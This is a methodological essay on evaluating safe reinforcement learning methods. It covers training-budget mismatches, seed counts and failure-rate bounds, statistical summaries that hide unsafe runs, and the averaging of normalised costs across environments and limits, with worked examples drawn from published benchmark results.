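Training a safe reinforcement learning method for longer can make its final policy safer, because the agent has more time to learn which behaviour is unsafe and a Lagrangian penalty has more time to settle. But each extra episode can also add to the harm done during training. A method trained for longer than the methods it is compared with may therefore look safer if researchers compare final policies, but more harmful if they compare total harm during training.

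### Longer training and the final policy

Two sets of published results for CPO suggest how large the first effect can be. *SGPC* trained CPO for 1 million steps on four speed-limit tasks, and for 3 million steps on a fifth speed-limit task and three navigation tasks. OmniSafe publishes results for the same eight tasks after 10 million steps. Both used OmniSafe's code and a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Shorter run | Cost, shorter run | Cost, 10 million steps | Return, shorter run | Return, 10 million steps |
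|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 million | 35.2 | 14.1 | 2,369 | 3,099 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 30.4 | 4.7 | 1,802 | 2,786 |
| Hopper | 1 million | 61.1 | 13.4 | 1,105 | 1,714 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 44.9 | 21.9 | 1,520 | 2,075 |
| Humanoid | 3 million | 1.7 | 0.2 | 5,393 | 6,465 |
| PointGoal1 | 3 million | 19.4 | 28.8 | 7.1 | 20.5 |
| CarGoal1 | 3 million | 29.6 | 43.3 | 12.1 | 25.5 |
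| PointButton1 | 3 million | 31.1 | 40.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

CPO meets the limit on two of the eight tasks in the shorter runs and on five in the longer ones. On all five speed-limit tasks, the longer run has a lower cost and a higher return.

On the navigation tasks, by contrast, costs were higher after 10 million steps. The return also more than doubled on the two goal tasks, so costs there probably rose because the robot crossed more hazards as it reached more goals. This doesn't explain PointButton1, where the return fell. CPO's pass on PointGoal1 after 3 million steps may only mean that the robot had not yet learned the task.

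This is not a controlled experiment, because the seeds and test episodes also differ. The costs also vary a lot. In the shorter runs, the standard deviation of CPO's cost on Ant is 44, which is larger than the mean. But the projection method CUP shows the same split, with lower costs in the longer runs on the first four tasks and higher costs on the three navigation tasks. Training length is a more plausible cause of this pattern than chance.

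### How a long run dilutes early harm

Because the cost rate is an average over all of training, it falls if a run continues after the agent has become safer. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 0.1 per step for its first million steps and 0.02 per step after that. After T million steps, where T is at least 1, its cost rate is

(0.1 + 0.02 × (T − 1)) / T = 0.02 + 0.08 / T.

Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a cost limit of 25. This agent's cost per episode is 100 at first and 20 later. The table shows how the same run looks if the researcher stops it at different points.

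| Training steps | Total cost | Cost rate | Share of training within the limit | Average excess ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 120,000 | 0.060 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 10 million | 280,000 | 0.028 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 16 million | 400,000 | 0.025 | 94% | 0.19 |

Between 2 million and 10 million steps, the cost rate falls by more than half, even though the total cost more than doubles. At 16 million steps, the average training episode just meets the limit, but the longer training has not made the first million steps any less dangerous.

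Ray and colleagues conceded this flaw but still preferred the cost rate to total cost, because it is more intuitive and allows rough comparisons between runs of somewhat different lengths. Their ranking rule prevents dilution by requiring equal training, so a paper that uses the cost rate without that requirement loses the protection.

The last two columns follow newer measures that have the same weakness. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the percentage of policies during training that were safe, which would rise from 50% to 90% for the example agent. *CRAX* reports "cumulative violation", which despite its name is the average amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the limit, divided by the limit. The average covers all training episodes, and those below the limit count as zero. The example agent's total excess is 75,000 at every stopping point, but its "cumulative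 violation" falls from 1.50 to 0.19.

All these measures are fair when every run has the same length. When lengths differ, total cost at least can't fall as training continues, though it makes longer runs look worse.

### Similar final costs after different amounts of harm

*CRAX* trains every method for 500 million steps, with ten seeds on each of eight environments. Its simulator runs on graphics processors, which makes such long training practical. For the easiest level of each environment, *CRAX* also measures violations during training for four methods: PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, FOCOPS and P3O. P3O is a variant of PPO that increases a penalty whenever the agent exceeds the limit.

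On two of the eight environments, none of the four methods exceeded the limit at any point. The final costs on the other six, with a limit of 25, were:

| Environment | PPO-Lagrangian | PID version | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 24.9 | 24.9 | 25.2 |
| Reacher Reach | 23.9 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| Spider Lift | 9.6 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 12.0 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| Point Push | 17.6 | 19.9 | 26.7 |
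| Point Circle | 25.3 | 21.8 | 29.0 |

The methods finished within three units of each other on the first three environments, and all finished inside the limit on Humanoid Velocity. But P3O accumulated the most violation during training on every one of these environments except Point Circle.

The difference was extreme on Humanoid Velocity, where P3O's final policy was well below the cost limit but its cost over all of training exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 per episode. Episodes there last at most 2,000 steps, so 500 million steps contain at least 250,000 episodes, and an average run accumulated more than 6 million units of cost above the limit.

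P3O did learn faster. Across the eight environments, its return during training averaged 59% of the best final return that any constrained method reached, compared with 51% for PPO-Lagrangian and 48% for the PID version. Someone training in a simulator might accept more violations in exchange for faster learning. On Humanoid Velocity, though, P3O finished with a lower return than PPO-Lagrangian (1,626 compared with 2,443) despite more violations.

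PID control, whose benefits were unclear in the tuning studies, also looks better when violations during training are counted. The PID version violated the limit less than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method violated it, even though its final cost was sometimes higher. A low violation score, like a low final cost, can reflect an agent that does very little. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit on Humanoid Velocity, but its return there was only 228.

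### How budgets come to differ

On-policy methods such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian tend to need more environment steps than other methods because they learn from the current policy's latest experience and then discard it. Off-policy methods such as SAC store and reuse past experience, and model-based methods learn to predict the environment and train on the predictions. Ray and colleagues argue that on-policy methods are also limited in how far they can reduce harm during training, because they must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

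*Safe Score Matching* has unequal budgets for this reason. On two speed-limit tasks, it trained the on-policy method RESPO for 10 million steps and its own method and three others for 1 million. The caption of the results table discloses this. On HalfCheetah, RESPO reached a return of 2,323 at a cost of 8.4, and the new method reached 2,754 at a cost of almost zero. RESPO had more training, so the unequal budgets can't explain the new method's lead. The extra steps would matter in a comparison of harm during training, since 9 million more steps at a cost of 8.4 per episode add about 76,000 units of cost.

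The same paper's flying tasks are harder to interpret because the training budget mixes iterations and time. Each rival trained for its recommended number of iterations or for at least three hours. The paper gives some figures for converting between the two. On one quadrotor task, the new method needed between a sixth and a quarter of the steps that two rivals needed, and it trained in about one hour, compared with 2.5 hours for the fastest rival.

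Budgets can also be equal in steps but unequal in computing time. *CRAX* gave PPO and SAC 500 million steps each in a separate comparison. On the Reacher task, PPO finished in 13 minutes and SAC took 41, partly because SAC used each stored step 16 times on average. SAC would have completed only about a third of its training in 13 minutes. An appendix reports the steps, reuse and times, so readers can compare the methods by steps or by computing time.

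#### Copied results and default lengths

Researchers sometimes copy a competing method's scores from an earlier paper instead of running the method themselves, and they can lose track of how long it was trained. If someone trained a new method for 10 million steps and took CPO's scores from *SGPC*, the new table would show CPO exceeding the limit on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, although CPO met it on all four after 10 million steps in OmniSafe's results. *SGPC* avoids this problem by rerunning competing methods for the same number of steps as its own.

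Copying earlier results is safer for offline methods, because the fixed dataset determines how much experience they have. In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report average and highest costs for BC-Safe on the MetaDrive tasks that match those of Liu and colleagues to two decimal places. This suggests that they reused the earlier results, which seems reasonable because they follow the same evaluation scheme. The methods may still need different amounts of computation, because BC-Safe has to be retrained whenever the cost limit changes, while Koirala and colleagues train their method independently of the limit.

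Default settings also cause confusion. OmniSafe's runs of 10 million steps and of about 1 million both consist of 500 rounds of collecting experience and updating the policy, but each round has 20,000 steps in the long run and 2,048 in the short one. At 1 million steps, a long run has completed only 50 rounds, while a short run has completed nearly all 500. A score reported for "1 million steps in OmniSafe" could come from a short run or from partway through a long one, and the two are not equivalent.

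The same algorithm can learn at different speeds in different implementations, even on nearly the same task. *CRAX* compared its PPO-Lagrangian implementation with OmniSafe's on matching versions of the Ant speed-limit task. Both reached a return of about 3,000, but the CRAX version levelled off after about 1 million steps and the OmniSafe version after about 1.9 million. Stopping both at 1 million steps would have made the CRAX version look much better.

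#### Pretraining and extra data

A method may also start with knowledge that other methods lack. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method stayed safe in every training episode. It also explains that this is hard when the agent starts from nothing, because a new model of the environment usually makes poorly calibrated predictions. Earlier data can help with that, but a method without such data has to gather its own and incurs cost in doing so. A method's budget should therefore include the number of steps in any starting dataset and the cost incurred in collecting them.

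*CRAX* counts pretraining as part of the budget. In one experiment, unconstrained PPO trained for half the steps, and a safe method then continued from its policy for the other half. This keeps the total number of steps equal across methods, but the first half of training ignores safety. On the hardest level of Point Goal, fully trained PPO had a cost of 193 per episode, nearly eight times the limit. Counting violations only in the second half would miss most of the harm.

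### What to hold equal

There are four main ways to match budgets, and each favours a different kind of method.

| Held equal | Favours | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Methods that reuse experience or learn a model | Long computing times |
| Wall-clock time | Fast code and methods that run well in parallel | Many more steps, and so more harm |
| Data, including pretraining and datasets | Methods that get the most from each example | Differences in computing effort |
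| Total violations | Cautious learners | Slow learning or inactivity |

When methods are matched by training time, the amount of practice each agent gets can also depend on the hardware and the simulator. *HASARD* (2025), a test suite in which agents act from camera images, was compared with Safety-Gymnasium by training on each for two hours on the same machine. HASARD produced far more experience and many more policy updates, though the test compared simulators rather than safe methods.

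Matching by total violations means stopping each run once its total cost reaches a set allowance. With an allowance of 100,000, the example agent would stop after 1 million steps, just before it became safe. An agent with a steady cost of 0.02 per step could continue to 5 million steps. This is a sensible test for real-world training, where the experimenter most needs to limit harm. It also needs a maximum number of steps, because a robot that never moves might never use up its allowance.

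The best budget measure depends on where training happens. If a robot learns on a real factory floor, every step takes time and every violation can do harm. If it learns in a simulator and only the final policy is deployed, violations during training hurt nobody, and computing time may be the scarcer resource. Papers that justify their methods by citing the dangers of real-world exploration should at least give every method the same number of steps and report total violations.

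### The case for unequal budgets

Some researchers would object to equal budgets because their method's contribution is that it needs less experience. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) makes this kind of argument for an off-policy method, which reached high returns in fewer steps than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. It also reports training hours per million steps on two tasks, so readers can check how much computation the saving in experience requires.

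This justifies showing that a new method succeeds early, but not implying that its rivals never succeed. *SGPC* acknowledges that CPO and CUP may need more steps and that their results were still improving on several tasks when training stopped. On Ant, its SAC-based method reached a return of 2,886 at a cost of 7.0 after 1 million steps. In OmniSafe's results, CPO reached a return of 3,099 at a cost of 14.1 after 10 million steps. Comparing these results supports a claim of efficiency better than CPO's failure at 1 million steps does, because it shows that the new method gets a similar return, more safely, in a tenth of the steps.

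Another argument for unequal budgets is that each method should train until it stops improving, so that the comparison shows the best it can do. Equal steps would penalise methods that learn slowly but end up safer. This approach works if the same stopping rule applies to every method and doesn't depend on reaching a low cost. Otherwise a researcher could stop a Lagrangian method during one of its dips below the cost limit. Even with a good rule, readers learn little from the result about how much harm each method did during training.

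### Reporting the whole run

The simplest solution is to publish complete training curves and a table of results at several cut-off points, such as 1, 3 and 10 million steps. Researchers should choose the cut-offs before the main runs. At each one, the table should give:

- the return and cost of the current policy;
- the total cost since training began, including any pretraining;
- the computing time used so far, with the hardware.

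The total should come from the episodes the agent learned from, not only from separate tests. Ray and colleagues recommend this to measure all of the agent's actual experience. This matters especially for agents that explore randomly in training but not in testing, because their test curves can understate the harm done during training.

If a method's settings depend on the planned training length, as they do in OmniSafe's two versions, results at the early cut-offs need to come from separate short runs. A copied result should appear only at the cut-off that matches its original training length, with the other entries left blank.

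Totals at two cut-offs also let readers undo the dilution of the cost rate. The example agent's total cost was 120,000 after 2 million steps and 280,000 after 10 million. Its cost rate between those points was therefore

(280,000 − 120,000) / 8,000,000 = 0.02,

which is within the limit, while its cost rate over the first 2 million steps was 0.06, well above it.

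## Running enough seeds and reporting the bad ones

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different policies. The seed determines the network's starting weights, the layouts the agent meets and the random actions it tries. Small early differences grow because each policy learns from the experience it collects. A researcher therefore has to train a method with several seeds to make a claim about the method and not just about one trained policy.

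### Variation between runs and between episodes

A single trained policy's cost also varies between episodes. Testing the policy in more episodes gives a better estimate of its cost, but no information about the policy that the next run would produce. Three runs tested for 100 episodes each give 300 episode costs, but only three observations of the method.

Tetteh and Fleming's September 2026 driving study shows how much training runs can differ. Every policy drove through the same 50 MetaDrive scenarios with the same traffic. On the medium setting, with a cost limit of 25, five runs of PPO-Lagrangian had mean costs of 203, 255, 214, 17 and 193. Only the fourth run met the limit, and the others had costs about eight to ten times as high as the limit. Someone who had trained only the fourth policy could have tested it in thousands of episodes and still misjudged the method.

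Variation between seeds matters more for cost than for return because cost has a limit. If three runs have returns of 18, 20 and 22, a reader who expects 20 will be roughly right about all of them. If three runs have costs of 21, 23 and 28 under a limit of 25, the average of 24 is within the limit, but one of the three policies exceeds it, and someone who trains the method once could get that policy.

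### What three, five or ten seeds can rule out

Three seeds is a common choice. Ray and colleagues used three for Safety Gym, and Liu and colleagues used three for DSRL. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, the November 2026 paper that introduces FOCAL, also uses three. Some 2026 work uses ten, including *CRAX* and Tetteh and Fleming's experiments on the hardest MetaDrive setting.

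If one run in five ends with an unsafe policy, the chance that n seeds show no failure is 0.8ⁿ. For three seeds that is 51%, so if many laboratories each tested the method with three seeds, about half would see no failures.

The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect record. The 95% bound is the failure rate p at which n clean runs would have only a 5% chance of happening:

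(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The last column below gives the corresponding bound when one run fails.

| Seeds | Chance of no failures if 20% of runs fail | Upper bound after no failures | Upper bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% | 39% |

Three clean runs are therefore compatible with a method that fails more often than it succeeds. Getting the bound below 20% takes 14 clean runs, below 10% takes 29, and below 5% takes 59.

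Showing that a method is unreliable takes far fewer runs than showing that it is reliable. If a method's inventors say that at most one run in 20 fails, and another laboratory sees two failures in three runs, the probability of a result that bad under that claim is less than 1%.

Whether 59 runs is too many depends on the task. Chemingui and colleagues report that each training run of their offline method takes about 20 minutes, so 59 runs on one task would take about 20 hours on a single graphics processor. On Tetteh and Fleming's FormulaOne race track, where a run takes around 20 hours, 59 runs would take about seven weeks.

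### Averages that hide a failed run

Many papers report each cost as a mean and a standard deviation over runs, and call the method safe if the mean is within the limit. Those two numbers are sometimes enough to show that a run failed. Suppose one of n runs has a cost of c and the others have none. The mean is c/n and the standard deviation is c/√n, which is √n times the mean, the highest ratio possible when costs can't be negative. So if three runs have a standard deviation of about 1.7 times the mean, one run had nearly all the cost, about three times the mean.

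Chemingui and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.68 ± 1.18 on the DroneRun task, where the limit is 1. The standard deviation is 1.74 times the mean, which is about as high as it can be for three runs with non-negative costs, so one run had about twice the permitted cost and the other two had almost none. The FOCAL paper reports 0.65 ± 1.10 on CarGoal2, which implies one run at about 1.9 times the limit. Both papers mark these results as safe.

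Less extreme results can also reveal a failed run. FOCAL's normalised cost on CarButton2 is 0.91 ± 0.41. If all three runs had met the limit, the standard deviation could have been at most about 0.16, with costs of 1, 1 and 0.73, so at least one run exceeded the limit. By the same check, FOCAL had at least one failed run on five of the 26 tasks, and FISOR had at least one on two. The true counts could be higher.

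Both methods still pass on every task because the benchmark's rule uses the average over runs, so a pass does not mean that every run was safe. Some of the failures may also be due to chance in testing, since each policy had only 20 test episodes.

Chemingui and colleagues checked whether three seeds were enough by comparing their results on eight tasks with results from six seeds. The average cost was within the limit on every task in both cases, and they concluded that the method is stable. On DroneRun, the cost went from 0.68 ± 1.18 with three seeds to 0.74 ± 0.67 with six. If all six runs had met the limit, their costs could not have varied that much around a mean of 0.74, so at least one run exceeded the limit even though the average met it.

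The six-seed results are supposed to include the original three seeds, but on three of the eight tasks they can't include the original results. On DroneCircle, for example, three runs averaging 0.23 total 0.69, while six runs averaging 0.02 total only 0.12. Chemingui and colleagues may have retrained or retested the original seeds. If so, the difference between 0.23 and 0.02 is evidence of how much the results vary.

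A single run can also change the explanation of a result. When Chemingui and colleagues raised the cost limit on BallRun from 20 to 40, the average normalised return doubled from 0.26 to 0.53, and the average cost stayed within the limit at 0.71 ± 1.24. They interpret results like this as the method taking advantage of the higher limit. But the standard deviations fit a different explanation, in which two runs kept a return of about 0.25 with no cost, and the third reached a return of about 1.1 at twice the permitted cost.

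### The interquartile mean

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends that researchers with small numbers of runs replace the mean with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A single outlying run then has little effect on the result, which also varies less between sets of seeds than the median does.

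The interquartile mean is a reasonable way to summarise typical return, but when used for cost it can hide a few very unsafe runs. Suppose nine runs have a cost of 10 and one has a cost of 200. The mean is 29, which exceeds a limit of 25, but the interquartile mean is 10, which is well below it. If a second run also had a cost of 200, the mean would rise to 48 and the interquartile mean would still be 10.

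Researchers usually pool scores across tasks before trimming, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a method has five runs on each of eight tasks, with a normalised cost of 0.5 in every run on six tasks and 8 in every run on the other two. The ten runs on those two tasks make up the highest quarter of the 40 scores. The interquartile mean excludes them all and comes to 0.5, even though the method exceeded the limit in every run on both tasks.

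Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, acknowledge that the interquartile mean needs fewer samples, but they use the ordinary mean in their own experiments. They argue that a measure should include the lower tail of performance if the aim is to find algorithms that work reliably on each problem. The argument is stronger for cost, where the bad tail is the upper one, because a safety claim is about the failures in that tail.

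Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value. For cost, this plot works much better than the interquartile mean, because its height at the cost limit is the share of runs that exceeded that limit.

### Bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval with each average, calculated by bootstrapping. For one task, the procedure is:

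1. Draw as many runs as there are in the results, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average of the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

With several tasks, they draw the runs separately within each task, so that every task keeps its original number.

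The bootstrap's weakness is that it can only reuse the runs it has. If three runs have costs of 18, 20 and 22, no draw can average more than 22, even if the next training run would have had a cost of 200. A draw has a 1 in 27 chance (about 3.7%) of containing only the lowest run, and the same chance of containing only the highest. Both chances exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so with three runs the interval always extends from the lowest run to the highest. If run costs follow a symmetric distribution, that range misses the true mean 25% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

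Tetteh and Fleming's results on the easiest MetaDrive setting show how much the choice of method matters with three seeds. The catastrophe rate (the share of episodes above four times the limit) was 20%, 12% and 10% in the three PPO-Lagrangian runs, and 28%, 50% and 20% with their CLIP-based method. The bootstrap interval for the increase was 5 to 35 percentage points, which appears to rule out chance.

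A permutation test is more conservative. It calculates how often a random division of the six runs into two groups of three would give a difference at least this large in the same direction. Two of the 20 possible divisions do, because two runs tied at 20%, so the probability is 10%. With three runs per method, this probability can never be below 5%, even if every run of one method is worse than every run of the other.

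### Removing outliers

Some researchers remove extreme values before they analyse the results. *Case Study*, a page in the OmniSafe library's documentation, compares seven safe algorithms on four tasks, with five seeds and 10 million training steps per run. It plots the return and cost of all training episodes after dropping any point more than three standard deviations from the mean. It does not report how many points this removed, or from which algorithms.

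Costs can't fall below zero, so a filter that removes outliers will mostly remove high ones. Suppose 9% of episodes have a cost of 150 and the rest have a cost of 10. The mean is 22.6 and the standard deviation is about 40, so a cut-off three standard deviations above the mean is about 143. The filter removes every dangerous episode, and the plot shows an agent whose cost is always 10.

OmniSafe uses its filtered plots partly to compare "Extremes", which it defines as the maximum constraint violation. The filter removes the highest costs first, so the plots can't show how bad the worst episodes were, though filtering might be harmless in a plot of typical behaviour. The page concludes that PPO-Lagrangian has larger extremes than the PID version and two other methods. That ordering may be right, since *CRAX* also found that PID control reduced violations during training.

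Excluding a run is sometimes legitimate. In Tetteh and Fleming's FormulaOne experiments, one run saved only its untrained starting policy, which had a mean cost of 308 in testing, while the other two runs of the same method had costs of 27 and 16. Tetteh and Fleming left the faulty run out of the method's average, explained why, and still published its result. Including it would have raised the average cost from 22 to 117.

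This exclusion is justified because the fault was in the saved file and had nothing to do with how the method learns. Excluding a run because its training diverged would not be justified, since divergence is a way for the method to fail. Researchers can check an exclusion by asking whether they would have thrown out the run for the same reason if its cost had been low.

### Results that depend on a few runs

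Even an average over ten seeds can rest largely on two of them. The published catastrophe rates for each seed show where the CLIP-based method's improvement of 12.2 percentage points on the hardest MetaDrive setting came from:

| Seed | PPO-Lagrangian | CLIP-based method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 26% | 24% | −2 |
| 123 | 22% | 10% | −12 |
| 456 | 60% | 18% | −42 |
| 789 | 14% | 40% | +26 |
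| 1337 | 34% | 12% | −22 |
| 2024 | 44% | 24% | −20 |
| 2718 | 24% | 20% | −4 |
| 3141 | 26% | 20% | −6 |
| 4242 | 34% | 20% | −14 |
| 5555 | 32% | 6% | −26 |

Seeds 456 and 5555 account for 68 of the net 122 points of improvement, or 56%. Without them, the average improvement is 6.8 points, but dropping the two most favourable seeds will shrink almost any result. Leaving out one seed at a time is a fairer test. The average improvement then ranges from 8.9 points without seed 456 to 16.4 without seed 789, so no single seed accounts for all of it. Nine of the ten seeds favour the new method, though some of its advantage may come from cars that hardly moved.

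Tetteh and Fleming also have a second set of runs, meant to test a different setting. The setting never took effect, so the runs accidentally replicated the first set. With five seeds, the CLIP-based method's catastrophe rate was 27.6%, only 4 points lower than PPO-Lagrangian's. Four of the seeds appeared in both sets, and even on those four the rates differed by 11.5 points. They conclude that the direction of the improvement is detectable but its size is imprecise, which seems fair.

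Reusing a seed number doesn't guarantee the same result. On FormulaOne, two runs with the same settings and seed 456 had average costs of 32.6 and 12.1 over the last ten rounds of training, so only the second stayed under the limit of 25. The study doesn't identify the cause. A common cause of such differences is that graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow during training. Publishing the seed numbers is good practice, but it doesn't replace publishing the result of every run.

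### How many seeds a ranking needs

Jordan, White and colleagues argue that comparing algorithms rigorously often takes too much computation to be practical. To find out how many seeds are enough, they first ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small classic problems about 334,000 times each and treated those results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked the conclusions against those results.

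Bootstrap intervals were often wrong in small experiments. The 95% intervals needed 10, 50 or 100 seeds to be as reliable as intended, depending on how the problems were weighted, and Jordan and colleagues advise against relying on them with fewer than 100. The intervals were also wide, averaging 0.15 with 100 seeds and equal weights, on a scale where most scores fall between 0 and 1. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds unless it was clearly ahead. Comparing fewer algorithms or adding more problems usually helped.

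They propose that researchers rely less on rankings and more on what they call scientific testing, where an experiment tests a specific idea about how an algorithm works. As an example, they used a small grid of four rooms to test whether methods for encouraging exploration improve the agent's behaviour everywhere or only in places it often visits. They found that starting episodes in rarely visited places improved behaviour much more widely. In their survey of 144 experimental reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% compared performance and only 35% included a scientific test.

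#### Applying the argument to safety

The experiments measured return, but Jordan and colleagues expect the same conclusions for other measures, because the number of seeds needed depends mainly on how similar the algorithms are. That is probably true for ranking methods by safety. If 10% of one method's runs fail and 20% of another's do, it takes about 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the failure rates are 10% and 40%, it takes about 32 runs of each.

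Testing one method against a fixed limit can take far fewer seeds than comparing two methods, because a second method adds no uncertainty and the costs don't need normalising. The number of seeds needed depends on how far the method's mean cost is from the limit. Suppose costs are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 8, and the limit is 25. If the true mean is 15, four seeds will typically be enough to show that the mean is within the limit, but if it is 23, about 45 are needed.

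This calculation assumes a bell curve, which doesn't describe a method that usually works and occasionally fails badly. It also concerns only the mean. If the true mean is 23 and the standard deviation is 8, about 40% of runs would exceed the limit, no matter how many seeds the researcher used to estimate the mean. Showing that nearly every run is safe still takes the dozens of seeds calculated earlier.

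Scientific tests can answer questions about safe methods that comparisons using only a few seeds can't. Tetteh and Fleming's method adds a term based on CLIP's image scores to the Lagrangian penalty update. They first compared runs with and without the term, using three seeds each, and got average costs of 40.2 and 40.7. That result shows very little, because variation between runs could easily hide a real effect.

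They then examined the mechanism directly, using 8,572 recorded updates from 189 runs. The new term was never larger than 0.005, while the gap between the measured cost and the limit was typically about 15. Recalculating the updates without the term changed the penalty by at most 0.00036 in any run. This is strong evidence that the term did almost nothing, and the check required no further training.

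But a test like this can't show how often a method fails. Someone might understand exactly why a Lagrangian penalty overshoots and still not know whether 2% or 20% of runs end unsafe. Jordan and colleagues would still use performance comparisons to check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment, but would make more modest claims based on them.

### What a small laboratory can claim

A laboratory that can afford only three to five runs per task can still support several useful claims:

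- **The method can produce a safe policy on this task.** One run is enough, if the researcher tests its policy in many new episodes.
- **This particular policy is safe.** This also depends on test episodes, not seeds. If the researcher picked the policy from several runs, the test episodes must be new.
- **The method does not reliably meet the limit.** Two clear failures in three runs are good evidence for this.
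- **All three runs met the limit.** This is a factual report, and the paper should add that the failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

So few runs can show that one method is safer than another only if the difference is very large, and they cannot show that a method is reliably safe.

Developers who train in a simulator may not need a method that works on every run, because they can train five policies, test each one thoroughly and deploy the best that passes. A method that fails one time in five then requires only somewhat more training and testing. Reliability still matters if training happens in the real world, where failed runs also do harm. Choosing a policy this way also depends on detecting the bad ones, which is difficult if they rarely fail.

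The final cost of every run, including failed runs, is the most useful thing to publish, whatever the number of seeds. It adds only a few numbers per task and lets readers calculate the mean, the failure rate and the worst result. The main table can then show "4 of 5 runs within the limit" beside the average cost.

A small laboratory can also compare fewer methods with more seeds each. Testing a new method and the strongest competing method with 12 seeds each takes 24 runs per task, the same as testing eight methods with three seeds each. If every run of the new method meets the limit, the upper bound on its failure rate is 22% with 12 seeds, compared with 63% with three.

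## Combining environments into one safety claim

Running several seeds in several environments produces dozens or hundreds of separate costs, but an abstract has room for only one or two numbers. Researchers usually average the normalised costs and call the method safe if the average is at most 1. Very cautious behaviour in one environment can then offset dangerous behaviour in another.

### How low costs cancel high ones

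The average cost across environments stays within the limit as long as the shortfalls below the limit total at least as much as the excesses above it. If a method has zero cost in nine of ten environments, its cost in the tenth can reach ten times the limit without the average exceeding the limit.

In Liu and colleagues' main table, the imitation method BC-Safe has an average normalised cost of 0.60 over 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It exceeds the limit of 1 on two of them, PointButton2 (1.10) and the Swimmer speed-limit task (1.07). These violations are small, but the average would still have been below the limit if BC-Safe's cost on PointButton2 had been seven times the limit.

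PPO-Lagrangian's results from Ji and colleagues are a more serious case. Its average cost over the 20 navigation tasks is 0.84, which is within the limit, but it exceeds the limit on six of them and reaches 2.56 on AntCircle1. Much of what offsets these violations in the average comes from four tasks on which the method was nearly inactive, with no cost and at most 13% of PPO's return. Without those four tasks, the average rises to 1.05 and the method fails.

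Cancellation can also reverse a comparison. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks in *DexDICE*, filtered behaviour cloning, which imitates only the recorded actions that a classifier accepts as safe, meets the limit on four tasks, and a competing method, DemoDICE-S, meets it on five. Yet filtered behaviour cloning passes with an average of 0.98, while DemoDICE-S fails with an average of 1.02.

Averaging costs across environments makes sense if low harm in one environment offsets high harm in another. For example, if cost stands for wear on a robot that divides its time equally between the tasks, the average predicts the total wear. If the robot divides its time unequally, the researcher should weight each task by the time spent on it. But averaging is misleading for a robot that only presses buttons, because low costs on running tasks don't reduce the harm it can do.

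A limit of zero rules out cancellation, because costs can't be negative. The average is then zero only if every cost is zero.

### Averaging over several limits

Liu and colleagues' average over three limits allows the same cancellation. Suppose a policy always costs 30. At the Safety-Gymnasium limits of 20, 40 and 80, its score is

(30/20 + 30/40 + 30/80) / 3 = (1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375) / 3 = 0.875,

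so it passes, although it exceeds the strictest limit by half. A method that adjusts to each limit can hide a larger violation. Costs of 50, 10 and 16 under the three limits average 0.98, even though the first is two and a half times its limit.

Liu and colleagues liken their scheme to average precision, a standard score for classifiers that combines results from many thresholds. The analogy is weaker for safety, because someone who needs a cost below 20 gains nothing when a method meets a limit of 80. Reporting "met the limits of 40 and 80, exceeded 20" takes little more space than the average and shows that person whether the method meets their limit.

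BC-Safe's 0.60 is also an average of averages. Each of its 15 task scores combines three limits and three seeds, so the 0.60 summarises 135 results. The published tables don't show how many of them were within their limits.

### When a summary disagrees with its table

Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms they tested keep their average cost within the limit on the speed-limit tasks. Their own table has eight safe algorithms and six such tasks, which makes 48 results, and four of them exceed 1:

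| Method | Task | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | HalfCheetah | 1.01 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Humanoid | 2.38 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Swimmer | 1.11 |
| FOCOPS | Swimmer | 1.30 |

The statement would be true of each algorithm's average over the six tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's average is 0.98, just inside the limit, even though its raw cost on the humanoid task is about 60. An accurate sentence would be about as short: "The safe algorithms met the limit in 44 of 48 cases, and the worst cost was 2.4 times the limit."

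### The ratio of return to cost

Some researchers try to capture safety and performance in one number by dividing average return by average cost. Ji and colleagues use this ratio to compare their SafePO library with older code on ten tasks. For TRPO-Lagrangian, the published scores give these results:

| Code | Average return | Average cost | Tasks over the limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 0.52 | 1.02 | 5 of 10 | 0.51 |
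| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.38 | 0.82 | 2 of 10 | 0.46 |

The SafePO version has the better ratio, although it exceeds the limit on half of the tasks and also on average. The ratio has no cutoff at the limit, so enough extra return can offset any violation.

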